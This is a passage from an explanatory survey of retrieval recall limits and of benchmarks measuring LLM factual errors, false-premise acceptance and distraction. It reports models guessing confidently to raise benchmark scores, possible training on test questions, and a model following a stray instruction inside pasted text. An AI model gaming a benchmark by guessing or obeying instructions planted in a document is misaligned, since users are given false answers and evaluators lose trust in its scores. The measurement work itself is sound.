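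When Weller and colleagues trained an embedding model on similar queries about other attributes, its recall in the top ten rose only from almost zero to 2.8%, so unfamiliar material does not explain these results. Training on the test queries themselves did work, but that amounts to memorising the answers.

Keyword search did well because each query named the attribute exactly as the documents did. Weller and colleagues made another version of the small test with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below that of most single-vector models. The score of Qwen3 Embedding, a single-vector model, fell by 38.9%.

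### Is the number of dimensions to blame?

Several replies in 2026 accept that embedding models do badly on LIMIT but dispute the explanation. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, show that if any gap in the scores is enough, however small, the number of dimensions needed depends on k, the number of documents to retrieve, and not on the size of the collection. Four dimensions are enough to retrieve any pair. If the documents are numbered and document t has the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴), then for any two documents a and b there is a query whose score, apart from an added constant, is −(t − a)²(t − b)². This expression is zero for a and b and negative for every other document.

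A real system could not use such vectors, because the gaps become too small once every vector has a length of one. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) analyse a closely related construction with 2k + 1 dimensions. For pairs among 50,000 documents, their formula guarantees a margin (half the gap) of about 7 × 10^−21, while computers usually store these numbers to about seven significant digits. They also show that good margins need relatively few dimensions. The best possible margin for sets of k documents among n is about 1/(2√k), and a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to come close to it.

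This ceiling on the margin limits what the larger figures in the original argument can show. Wang and colleagues give the exact maximum gap as n/√(k(n − 1)(n − k)), which is close to 1/√k in a large collection. The gap of 0.2 that Weller and colleagues require is therefore impossible for sets of more than about 25 documents. The minimums of 425 and 3,296 dimensions are correct, but they apply to a task that is impossible with any number of dimensions, so they don't show whether today's vectors are too short. For sets of 10, the task is possible, and the minimum of 52 dimensions is far below what real models have.

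Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without any text. They adjusted the vectors directly to make every pair of documents retrievable, and added documents until this failed. From the trend, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions could handle about 4 million documents and 4,096 about 250 million, which would not be enough for the web. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training objective and needed close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, so the original trend seems to reflect the training method more than the geometry.

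Each LIMIT query has only two correct documents. In the experiment without text, 12 dimensions were enough for the dataset's 46 answer documents, so a shortage of dimensions probably doesn't explain why models with thousands of them fail. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that dimensionality alone cannot explain the results.

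Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested whether the fault lay in the query encoder, which turns the question into a vector. On 20 datasets, including LIMIT, they kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for a vector for each query that would return as many of the right documents as possible. These vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets, while the vectors the encoders produced rarely exceeded 50% and were often below 25%.

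Extra training mostly taught the encoders to memorise. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, two encoders had average recall of 0.957 and 0.982 on their training queries but 0.148 and 0.245 on new ones. On LIMIT, one of them scored 0.068 on new queries even though it had seen every answer document in training.

The 95% ceiling is generous because each query's vector was chosen using the answer, while an encoder has only the question. Nobody has shown that an encoder could close the whole gap, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that part of it may come from how they trained their encoder. Still, some query vector could have retrieved most of the missed documents, so the shape of the index did not cause most of the misses.

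*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) gives the number of dimensions a larger role. It manually analyzed 500 failed product searches and attributes 40.2% of them to vectors with too few dimensions. Its vectors had at most 384 dimensions, and hard queries needed 256, so the limit may matter more for small models. But it is hard to tell by inspecting a failed search whether its vectors had too few dimensions or were merely in the wrong place.

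Searches that keep several vectors per document do better than those that keep only one. The usual design stores a vector for each word or word fragment, finds the best match in the document for each part of the query, and adds up the scores. In the original LIMIT test, a model of this kind beat the single-vector models but was far from perfect. After Wikum and colleagues trained it on LIMIT queries, it reached a recall of 0.998 on new ones. Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, gives a theoretical reason to expect an advantage. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) describes a family of tasks for which the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the size of the task. Storing several vectors per document makes the index much larger.

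### When every document matters

A recall of 90% is often good enough when one document can answer the question, but much less so when the answer depends on several. Suppose a question needs five documents, and the search finds each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. On average the search still returns 90% of the needed documents, but about four in ten answers are based on an incomplete set.

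| Chance of finding each document | 1 document needed | 2 needed | 5 needed | 10 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Losses also compound along the pipeline. If each of the six steps from index to prompt keeps 95% of the relevant documents that reach it, only about 74% get to the model.

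The table assumes that the search finds or misses each document independently, which is rarely quite right. If the five documents sit in one folder that the software never indexed, the search will miss them together. If each document still has a 90% chance of being found overall, the chance of finding all five could be as high as 90%. That chance falls to 50% if the search never misses more than one of the five.

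Repetition has the opposite effect. If any one of the five documents is enough, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is one in 100,000. This is one reason a search can be excellent on popular subjects and poor on a contract with a single decisive amendment.

### Sampling the rejected pile

If researchers have a complete list of the relevant documents, as when they test a product against a finished literature review, they can count the ones a search missed. Otherwise they can estimate the number by checking a random sample of the documents the search did not return, as Blair and Maron did in their 1985 study of lawyers' searches.

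Suppose a search returns 60 relevant documents and leaves 9,900 documents behind. A reviewer reads 500 of these at random and finds that 5 are relevant, or 1%. If the rest of the pile is similar, it contains about 99 relevant documents:

estimated recall = 60 / (60 + 99) ≈ 38%

The estimate is rough because it depends on only five finds. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant documents in the pile is about 0.33% to 2.3%, which means between 32 and 229 missed documents and a recall between 21% and 65%. If the reviewer read four times as many documents (2,000) and found 20 relevant ones, the range for recall would narrow to roughly 28% to 50%, which is still wide.

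Even if none of the 500 sampled documents is relevant, we can be 95% confident only that the pile holds fewer than about 60 relevant ones, so recall could still be as low as 50%.

Small mistakes by the reviewer matter a great deal when relevant documents are so rare. If she wrongly marks one in every 200 irrelevant documents as relevant, she will add two or three false finds to the sample, about half of the five. The method also requires access to the rejected pile, which a company has for its own archive but someone using a web search engine does not. The pile contains only what the software indexed, so a sample cannot include a file that nobody uploaded.

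### Comparing two searches

Another method, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake, needs no access to the pile. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and count how many are marked. For documents, a second search takes the place of the second catch.

Suppose the first search finds 40 relevant documents and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second search has found 20 of the first one's 40, which suggests that it finds about half of all the relevant documents. If its 30 documents are half of the total, there are 60:

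estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the two searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different documents, leaving about 10 of the estimated 60 that neither search found. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and an approximate 95% range for the total runs from the 50 already found to about 70.

The calculation assumes that a document found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some documents are easy for both searches to find and others are hard for both. Suppose there are 100 relevant documents. Each search has a 0.9 chance of finding any of the 50 easy ones and a 0.1 chance of finding any of the 50 hard ones. On average, each search finds 50 documents, with 41 in common, so the calculation gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 relevant documents. Together the searches find 59, so the calculation implies that only about 2 are missing when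 the true number is 41.

Searches that use the same index, or embedding models trained on similar text, are likely to share such blind spots. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that the blind spots of ready-made retrieval models are regular enough for a simple program to predict which people, places or other named things a model will miss. The extreme case is a document that neither search can find, such as the scanned amendment. It isn't in either count or in the overlap, so the estimate leaves it out.

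Using two very different methods, such as keyword and vector search, reduces this problem but can cause the opposite error. If one search mostly finds documents that repeat the query's words and the other mostly finds paraphrases, they will overlap less than independent searches would. With only 5 documents in common instead of 20, the formula would estimate a total of 240 documents, which may be far too many. Shared blind spots are more dangerous for a reader, because a large overlap makes the search seem complete.

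## Experiments on questions answered from memory

False answers are easier to count than missed documents because experimenters can choose questions they already know the answers to. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without documents or a search engine, and the experimenter compares each reply with an answer key.

### Choosing and grading the questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark, each question needed a single answer that was supported by evidence and would not change over time. It also had to be answerable as of 2023 and hard for the leading models. A typical question is which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree.

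*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test made up of questions that many users have shown interest in and whose answers Wikipedia supports. Models have very probably been trained on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to store or recall the fact, rather than that the fact was missing from its training data.

The developers of these tests look for questions that current models get wrong, so a 40% error rate on such a test does not show how often the model errs on everyday questions. The error rate is mainly useful for comparing models on the same version of the test.

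A second language model usually grades the replies. SimpleQA has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth, partially correct, for answers that are right but not precise enough. One of its questions asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value, the question counts as not attempted.

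Borderline cases can be hard to grade. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google ran SimpleQA's original grader ten times on each reply and read the replies whose grades varied most. Approximate numbers were a common cause of the variation. Under the old instructions, the grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key gave 2,111,578. Their corrected edition, *SimpleQA Verified*, gives an acceptable range for such numbers.

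In the new edition, a reply such as "it may be 1820, but please check" counts as incorrect if the year is wrong. The error counts in these tests therefore include wrong answers given with a warning, which are not confident inaccuracies in the sense used here.

### Three error rates

There are several ways to calculate an error rate from graded replies. Suppose two models receive the same 100 questions.

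| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 32 | 36 |
| Declined | 8 | 24 |
| Errors per question | 32/100 = 32% | 36/100 = 36% |
| Errors per question not answered correctly | 32/40 = 80% | 36/60 = 60% |
| Errors per answer given | 32/92 = 35% | 36/76 = 47% |

Model A answers more questions correctly, makes fewer errors, and is more likely to be right when it answers. Its figure in the second-to-last row is still worse because that rate leaves out the 60 questions it got right. Of the other 40, it guessed wrongly on 32 and declined 8.

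Jackson and colleagues call this second rate the hallucination rate and calculate it by dividing the number of incorrect answers by the total number of incorrect, partially correct and declined answers. It measures how often a model answers incorrectly when it cannot give the right answer, but newspaper readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have received needs the third rate.

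### SimpleQA and its corrected edition

When SimpleQA appeared, GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of its questions correctly. Haas and colleagues later found that the benchmark was repetitive and that some of its reference answers were wrong. For example, 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of the questions asked for a date.

The researchers removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other. They then removed 809 more because the websites supporting the answers restricted how AI companies may use their content. This step was unrelated to the questions' quality, and it may have made the test less representative of obscure facts, which often appear on only a few websites. Balancing the topics left 1,218 questions, of which the researchers discarded 145 because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. A final filter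 for difficulty left 1,000.

The table shows results for five of the models tested in 2025, all without search. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Errors per question not answered correctly | Errors per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 89% | 46% |
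| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 95% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 20% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 28% | 57% |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 behaved very differently when they lacked the knowledge to answer. Claude declined almost two-thirds of the questions, which spared its users many false answers, but the answers it did give were as unreliable as GPT-5's.

The headline score on this test is F1, which combines the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with the share of its attempts that are correct. In terms of the counts it equals:

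F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the score whenever that chance is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.6%, so it would gain from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right. For Claude Opus 4, with an F1 of 28.3%, the threshold was only 14%. A model can therefore raise its score with answers that are much more likely to be wrong than right, although wild guesses still lower it.

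Where Haas and colleagues had a choice of questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new edition than on the old one, and at least some of that drop must come from this selection.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, created the AA-Omniscience benchmark to test models on questions closer to professional work. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, filtered them for difficulty and revised them. For instance, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case from 2020, because the original question had more than one answer.

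The prompt tells the model that admitting it does not know is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score then counts each wrong answer as heavily as a correct one:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8, although it answered 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for both Grok 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions and its index was about −10.

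Jackson and colleagues describe Claude 4.5 Haiku as having lower knowledge but higher reliability, because its hallucination rate was only 26%. However, it answered only 16% of questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. Excluding partial answers, about 58% of its answers were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5. Haiku was more reliable only in that it was less likely to answer questions it could not get right.

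Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the index has its own weakness, since a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. They also note that the questions are all in English, that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, and that using GPT-5 to write the questions might favour related models. The best model varied by field. Grok 4 led in health, for example, and Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, so an overall ranking is a poor guide for a hospital or a law firm.

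Larger models tended to be more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Learning more facts seems to be partly separate from learning when to decline to answer.

### Was GPT-5.5 wrong nine times out of ten?

In April 2026, Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* reported that OpenAI's new model had a record accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. According to the article, the model was confidently wrong nearly nine times out of ten when it went beyond its training data, and it gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one.

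Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same test. The 86% is a share of the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. Out of every hundred questions, it answered about 57 correctly and 37 wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the other six.

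The figure of 1.51 is wrong because the article divided 86, a percentage of the missed questions, by 57, a percentage of all questions. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one.

This is still a poor result, because the prompt had told GPT-5.5 to admit ignorance. When the model could not give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one. But the questions were difficult, and the result does not mean that nine out of ten of its answers, or even half, were false.

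### The newest scores

Scores have risen quickly since the first results. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model scored 13 on the index, mostly because it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 67%.

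The lowest hallucination rate on that page, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declines nearly everything it does not know.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, so most models score lower on the new version than on the old one. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 is again the most accurate, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

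Any two of these measures determine the third. If c is the accuracy and h the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the net score is c − h(1 − c). Carbon's accuracy must therefore be about (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or 59%, and it answered about 5% of all questions incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions incorrectly, so its hallucination rate is roughly 69%.

Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answered about nine more correctly than Carbon, but it also gave about 17 more wrong answers. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. Argon had an even lower hallucination rate but did not reach the top three for net score, so it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

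Artificial Analysis publishes only a tenth of its questions, so that developers cannot train models on the whole set. If many developers had trained on the published tenth, their models should score higher on it than on the rest. Across 86 models, scores were on average 0.2 points higher on the private questions. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation of the public questions, though an individual model could still have memorised them.

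### A cautious model and a guessing one

Developers also publish figures in their models' system cards. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues used figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 card to compare GPT-5-mini (which the card calls gpt-5-thinking-mini), a cautious model, with o4-mini, an older model that nearly always answers. For their *Nature* paper, they later reran the comparison on SimpleQA, first with the plain question and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

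| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| System card | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun, plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

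On the plain questions, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, but it is slightly less accurate when both have to guess. Its lead therefore came from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

The figures for GPT-5-mini also indicate how well it chose when to decline. When instructed to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions but got only about six more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the forced guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction. The model could evidently partly distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, though most of its voluntary answers were wrong.

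GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the same benchmark was 22% in the system card but 16% in the rerun. The gap may be due to different settings, since the rerun used the defaults of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. This six-point gap is larger than many of the differences companies advertise between rival models.

The *Nature* paper also mentions a "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for each correct answer and deducts one for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience uses the same scoring.

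### What happens when a question rewards abstention

In the main experiment in the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared two ways to reduce false answers. An open rubric gave partial credit for abstaining, and a consistency check had the model abstain if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

The paper reports each model's score with no penalty for errors and with a one-point penalty for each error. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, and the share left after correct and wrong answers is what the model declined to answer. The table gives these shares for questions asked without a scoring rule in the prompt.

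| Model | Correct, wrong, declined | The same with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for the first three models and about a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some of each model's correct answers, and Grok 4 lost the most. In the remaining errors, the model gave two false answers that it judged consistent, so a user who checks an answer by asking the question again may get the same false answer.

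Stating the reward in the prompt had a smaller effect, which varied more between models. When the prompt offered half a point for abstaining, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, scores at that penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, but only from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. The consistency check without any instruction did better than the stated reward for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and about equally well for the other two models. Combining the two methods gave the best score for every model.

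When the prompt instead said that only correct answers counted, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 37% to 46%, because it had been declining some questions that it could answer correctly. Making a model more cautious means losing some of these correct answers.

The check adds work because each question needs two answers and a comparison. Kalai and colleagues note that other methods may work better. They used default settings throughout and did not intend the experiment to rank the four models.

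### Signals inside the model

If a model is better than chance at declining questions it can't answer correctly, something in its internal activity must distinguish them from questions it can. Researchers have looked for that signal and altered it to see whether the model's answers change. This gives stronger evidence than a correlation would that the signal affects the answers.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They sorted the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could recall facts about them. Across all four categories, some features were active mainly on names the model knew and others mainly on names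 it did not.

They then changed the strength of these features while the chat version of the model was answering. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the model decline questions about names it knew. Strengthening a "known" feature made it answer questions about unfamiliar names with invented facts. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, before post-training taught it to decline. This suggests that the model developed a signal of familiarity in pretraining and learned in post-training to use it when deciding whether to answer.

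*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how features influence one another between the question and the answer. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for familiar names suppress this group, so the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but does not answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names in the Batkin question, the model named a sport for him too.

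This mechanism could explain one kind of confident error. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model lacked the particular fact. Weakening the "known" features made the model more likely to decline.

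Both studies tested a small range of questions, mostly about named people and things, on models that are now old. Anthropic's researchers also worked on a simplified copy of the model, and said their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions show that these features can cause a model to answer or decline, but not that they account for most false answers.

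Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) dispute a more optimistic reading of such results in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. They compared false answers that draw on a model's associations with the subject to false answers that do not. Those based on associations went through much the same internal process as correct answers and were hard to tell apart from them, while the others left a distinct internal trace. This fits the Karpathy example. A detector built on familiarity should catch many false statements about little-known people but miss many about famous ones.

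### Beyond the answer key

Closed-book scores do not predict how a product with search will perform. When Haas and colleagues allowed the models to use tools, their scores on SimpleQA Verified were nearly perfect. This is encouraging for public facts, but the test contains only questions whose answers somebody had already found on a web page, so the scores do not show that a model could find a notice period in a company's private files. Memory still helps during a search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that does not recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

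*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open how well these results carry over to long answers. A model writing a biography can leave out facts it is unsure of, whereas a test question requires one particular fact. But a long answer also gives the model many more chances to make mistakes.

An answer key also limits the questions a test can include. Test developers have to leave out questions that are ambiguous or that no source can settle, although people ask such questions every day. They can also only include questions that somebody thought of. An employee who asks about a contract's notice period may also need to know that the contract renews automatically next week, but a model that answers only "ninety days" would still get full marks.

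## Experiments on irrelevant answers

An irrelevant answer may be entirely true, so checking for false statements against an answer key can miss it. For example, if an employee asks how to end a contract and an assistant correctly quotes the clause on price rises, the assistant has failed to answer the question. To detect such failures, experimenters write requests for which the tempting reply differs from the right one, or requests so flawed that the only good reply is to point out the flaw.

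### Four ways to miss the question

The most obvious failure is an answer unrelated to the prompt, such as a paragraph on gardening in reply to a question about notice periods.

A model can also answer a similar but more common question instead of the one it was asked. The employee will notice this if she compares the reply with the wording of her question, but she may miss it if she skims.

Users have a harder time noticing that a model has accepted a false or meaningless premise. If a user asks why a contract has no notice clause when it does have one, the assistant might list reasons companies leave such clauses out. The reply fits what she already believes, so she has no reason to doubt it.

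Distracting text in the prompt can also make a model answer wrongly or follow the wrong instruction. Suppose a user pastes in a whole contract and asks how much notice she must give to end it. If the model gives the notice period for price rises, she would have to reread the contract to find the mistake. She would notice the problem immediately if the model instead obeyed a stray instruction in the pasted text and replied in French.

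### The eyes of the sun

In July 2020, Kevin Lacker questioned GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, and published the results as *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. GPT-3 did well on simple factual questions, but it also replied that the sun has one eye. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* recounts another of its replies, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. GPT-3 could only continue a text, so Lacker began each session with a list of sample questions and factual answers, which made another short factual answer the natural continuation.

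Two years later, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter described similar replies to questions such as one about carrying Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. He concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its words and could not tell when it was babbling. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that adding one instruction made GPT-3 flag many nonsensical questions. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3, given this instruction, was actually separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and would also reject questions that were odd but meaningful. He designed an experiment to test this.

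A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that later chat models apparently handled Hofstadter's examples correctly. This is weak evidence of a general improvement because developers can train models on famous questions, so a convincing test needs new ones. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) raised the suspicion that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on questions it had failed earlier, citing the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI had hired to label data.

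### Nonsense in professional language

Gostev's *BullshitBench* uses nonsense questions that are harder to recognise. The 100 questions in its second version cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and they use real terminology in a way that looks legitimate. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense.

Arena published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with clear pushback rates ranging from 2% to 91%. Newer models have since replaced those in the table, but the table shows how differently three developers' models changed.

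| Developer | Clear pushback, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 12%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 15%, Gemini 3 Pro 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 91% |

Models often scored lower when they reasoned longer before answering. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve any problem they are given, without checking whether they should.

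*BullshitBench v2*, an independent re-analysis of 8,000 of the replies, offers another explanation. Under the grading instructions, a reply fails if its helpful content outweighs its objection, and reasoning lengthened the replies of most models outside the Claude family. About 6% of the failed replies explicitly flagged the nonsense. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term and then built a scoring system for it.

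The score therefore measures whether a model clearly objects, which is narrower than whether it notices that something is wrong. This is probably the right thing to measure for users. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro rejected a question outright when run without reasoning, but with reasoning it called the question "magnificent" and offered to synthesise an answer. The re-analysis credits the second reply with deeper understanding, yet a user who received it would think the question made sense.

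### False premises in ordinary requests

Most flawed requests contain a single mistake in an otherwise sensible question, and the position of the mistake in the sentence affects how often the model answers wrongly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on falsehoods about 25 facts, each framed in five ways. When the falsehood was a premise of the question, the model answered 18 of the 25 wrongly. In the other four framings, it made between one and four errors. This suggests that asking why a contract has no notice clause, when it does have one, is more likely to produce a wrong answer than asking whether it has one.

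*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which models are less likely to correct a falsehood when it is part of a routine task, such as "Explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion." These failures don't require a knowledge gap, since a model may correct the same falsehood when asked about it directly. But another example in the study is a request to compare two invented AI models, Gemini 4.5 and GPT-6.5. Without a search, a model cannot distinguish a product that doesn't exist from one released after its training ended.

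The most informative tests pair each flawed request with a sound one. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 such pairs of requests for recommendations. The models caught the flaw in 49.45% of the flawed requests. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a language model that runs on users' own devices invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. The rates for other small models were at least 42 percentage points lower.

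*XYBench* (2026) covers requests in which the user has chosen the wrong method for their goal. For example, an employee might ask how to search the contract folder for the word "notice" when the amendment she needs doesn't contain that word. Checking the facts in her request would not reveal the problem, because some misconceptions involve no false statement.

### The familiar question next door

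In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 popular riddles to test whether models answer the question asked or a better-known one. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the solution is simply that Monday is three days after Friday.

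Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each riddle ten times. They got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants, who answered six riddles each, got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. Nine out of ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if the trick were still there.

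Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Models given the first 40% of each original riddle could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so their error rates may differ with reasoning switched on.

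In early 2026, this question spread widely: "The car wash is 100 metres away, so should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 this question 20 times, and it never gave the right answer. The advice to walk would suit a trip to a café. A reader would probably notice the mistake here, but only because they know what a car wash is for.

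*The Model Says Walk* (2026) investigated the cause by varying the distance. At 100 metres, six of seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving. Distance affected every model's choice, including GPT-OSS-120B's, which should not have happened if the models had understood that the car must be there. The need for the car only somewhat increased their preference for driving at each distance. A single correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has understood the request.

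Jo found that telling Claude to set out the situation and the task before answering raised its score to 85%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction worked in all 100 trials when used alone, but in none of 20 trials inside one longer prompt of the kind that commercial products use, and in six of 20 inside another.

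### When the prompt says too much

Distractor experiments start with a question that a model can answer and add text that should make no difference. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 existing test sets. In separate runs, it added a random document, an unrelated chat history, or text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 84.4% without added text, 72.0% with either the random document or the chat history, and 69.8% with the text written to resemble the question.

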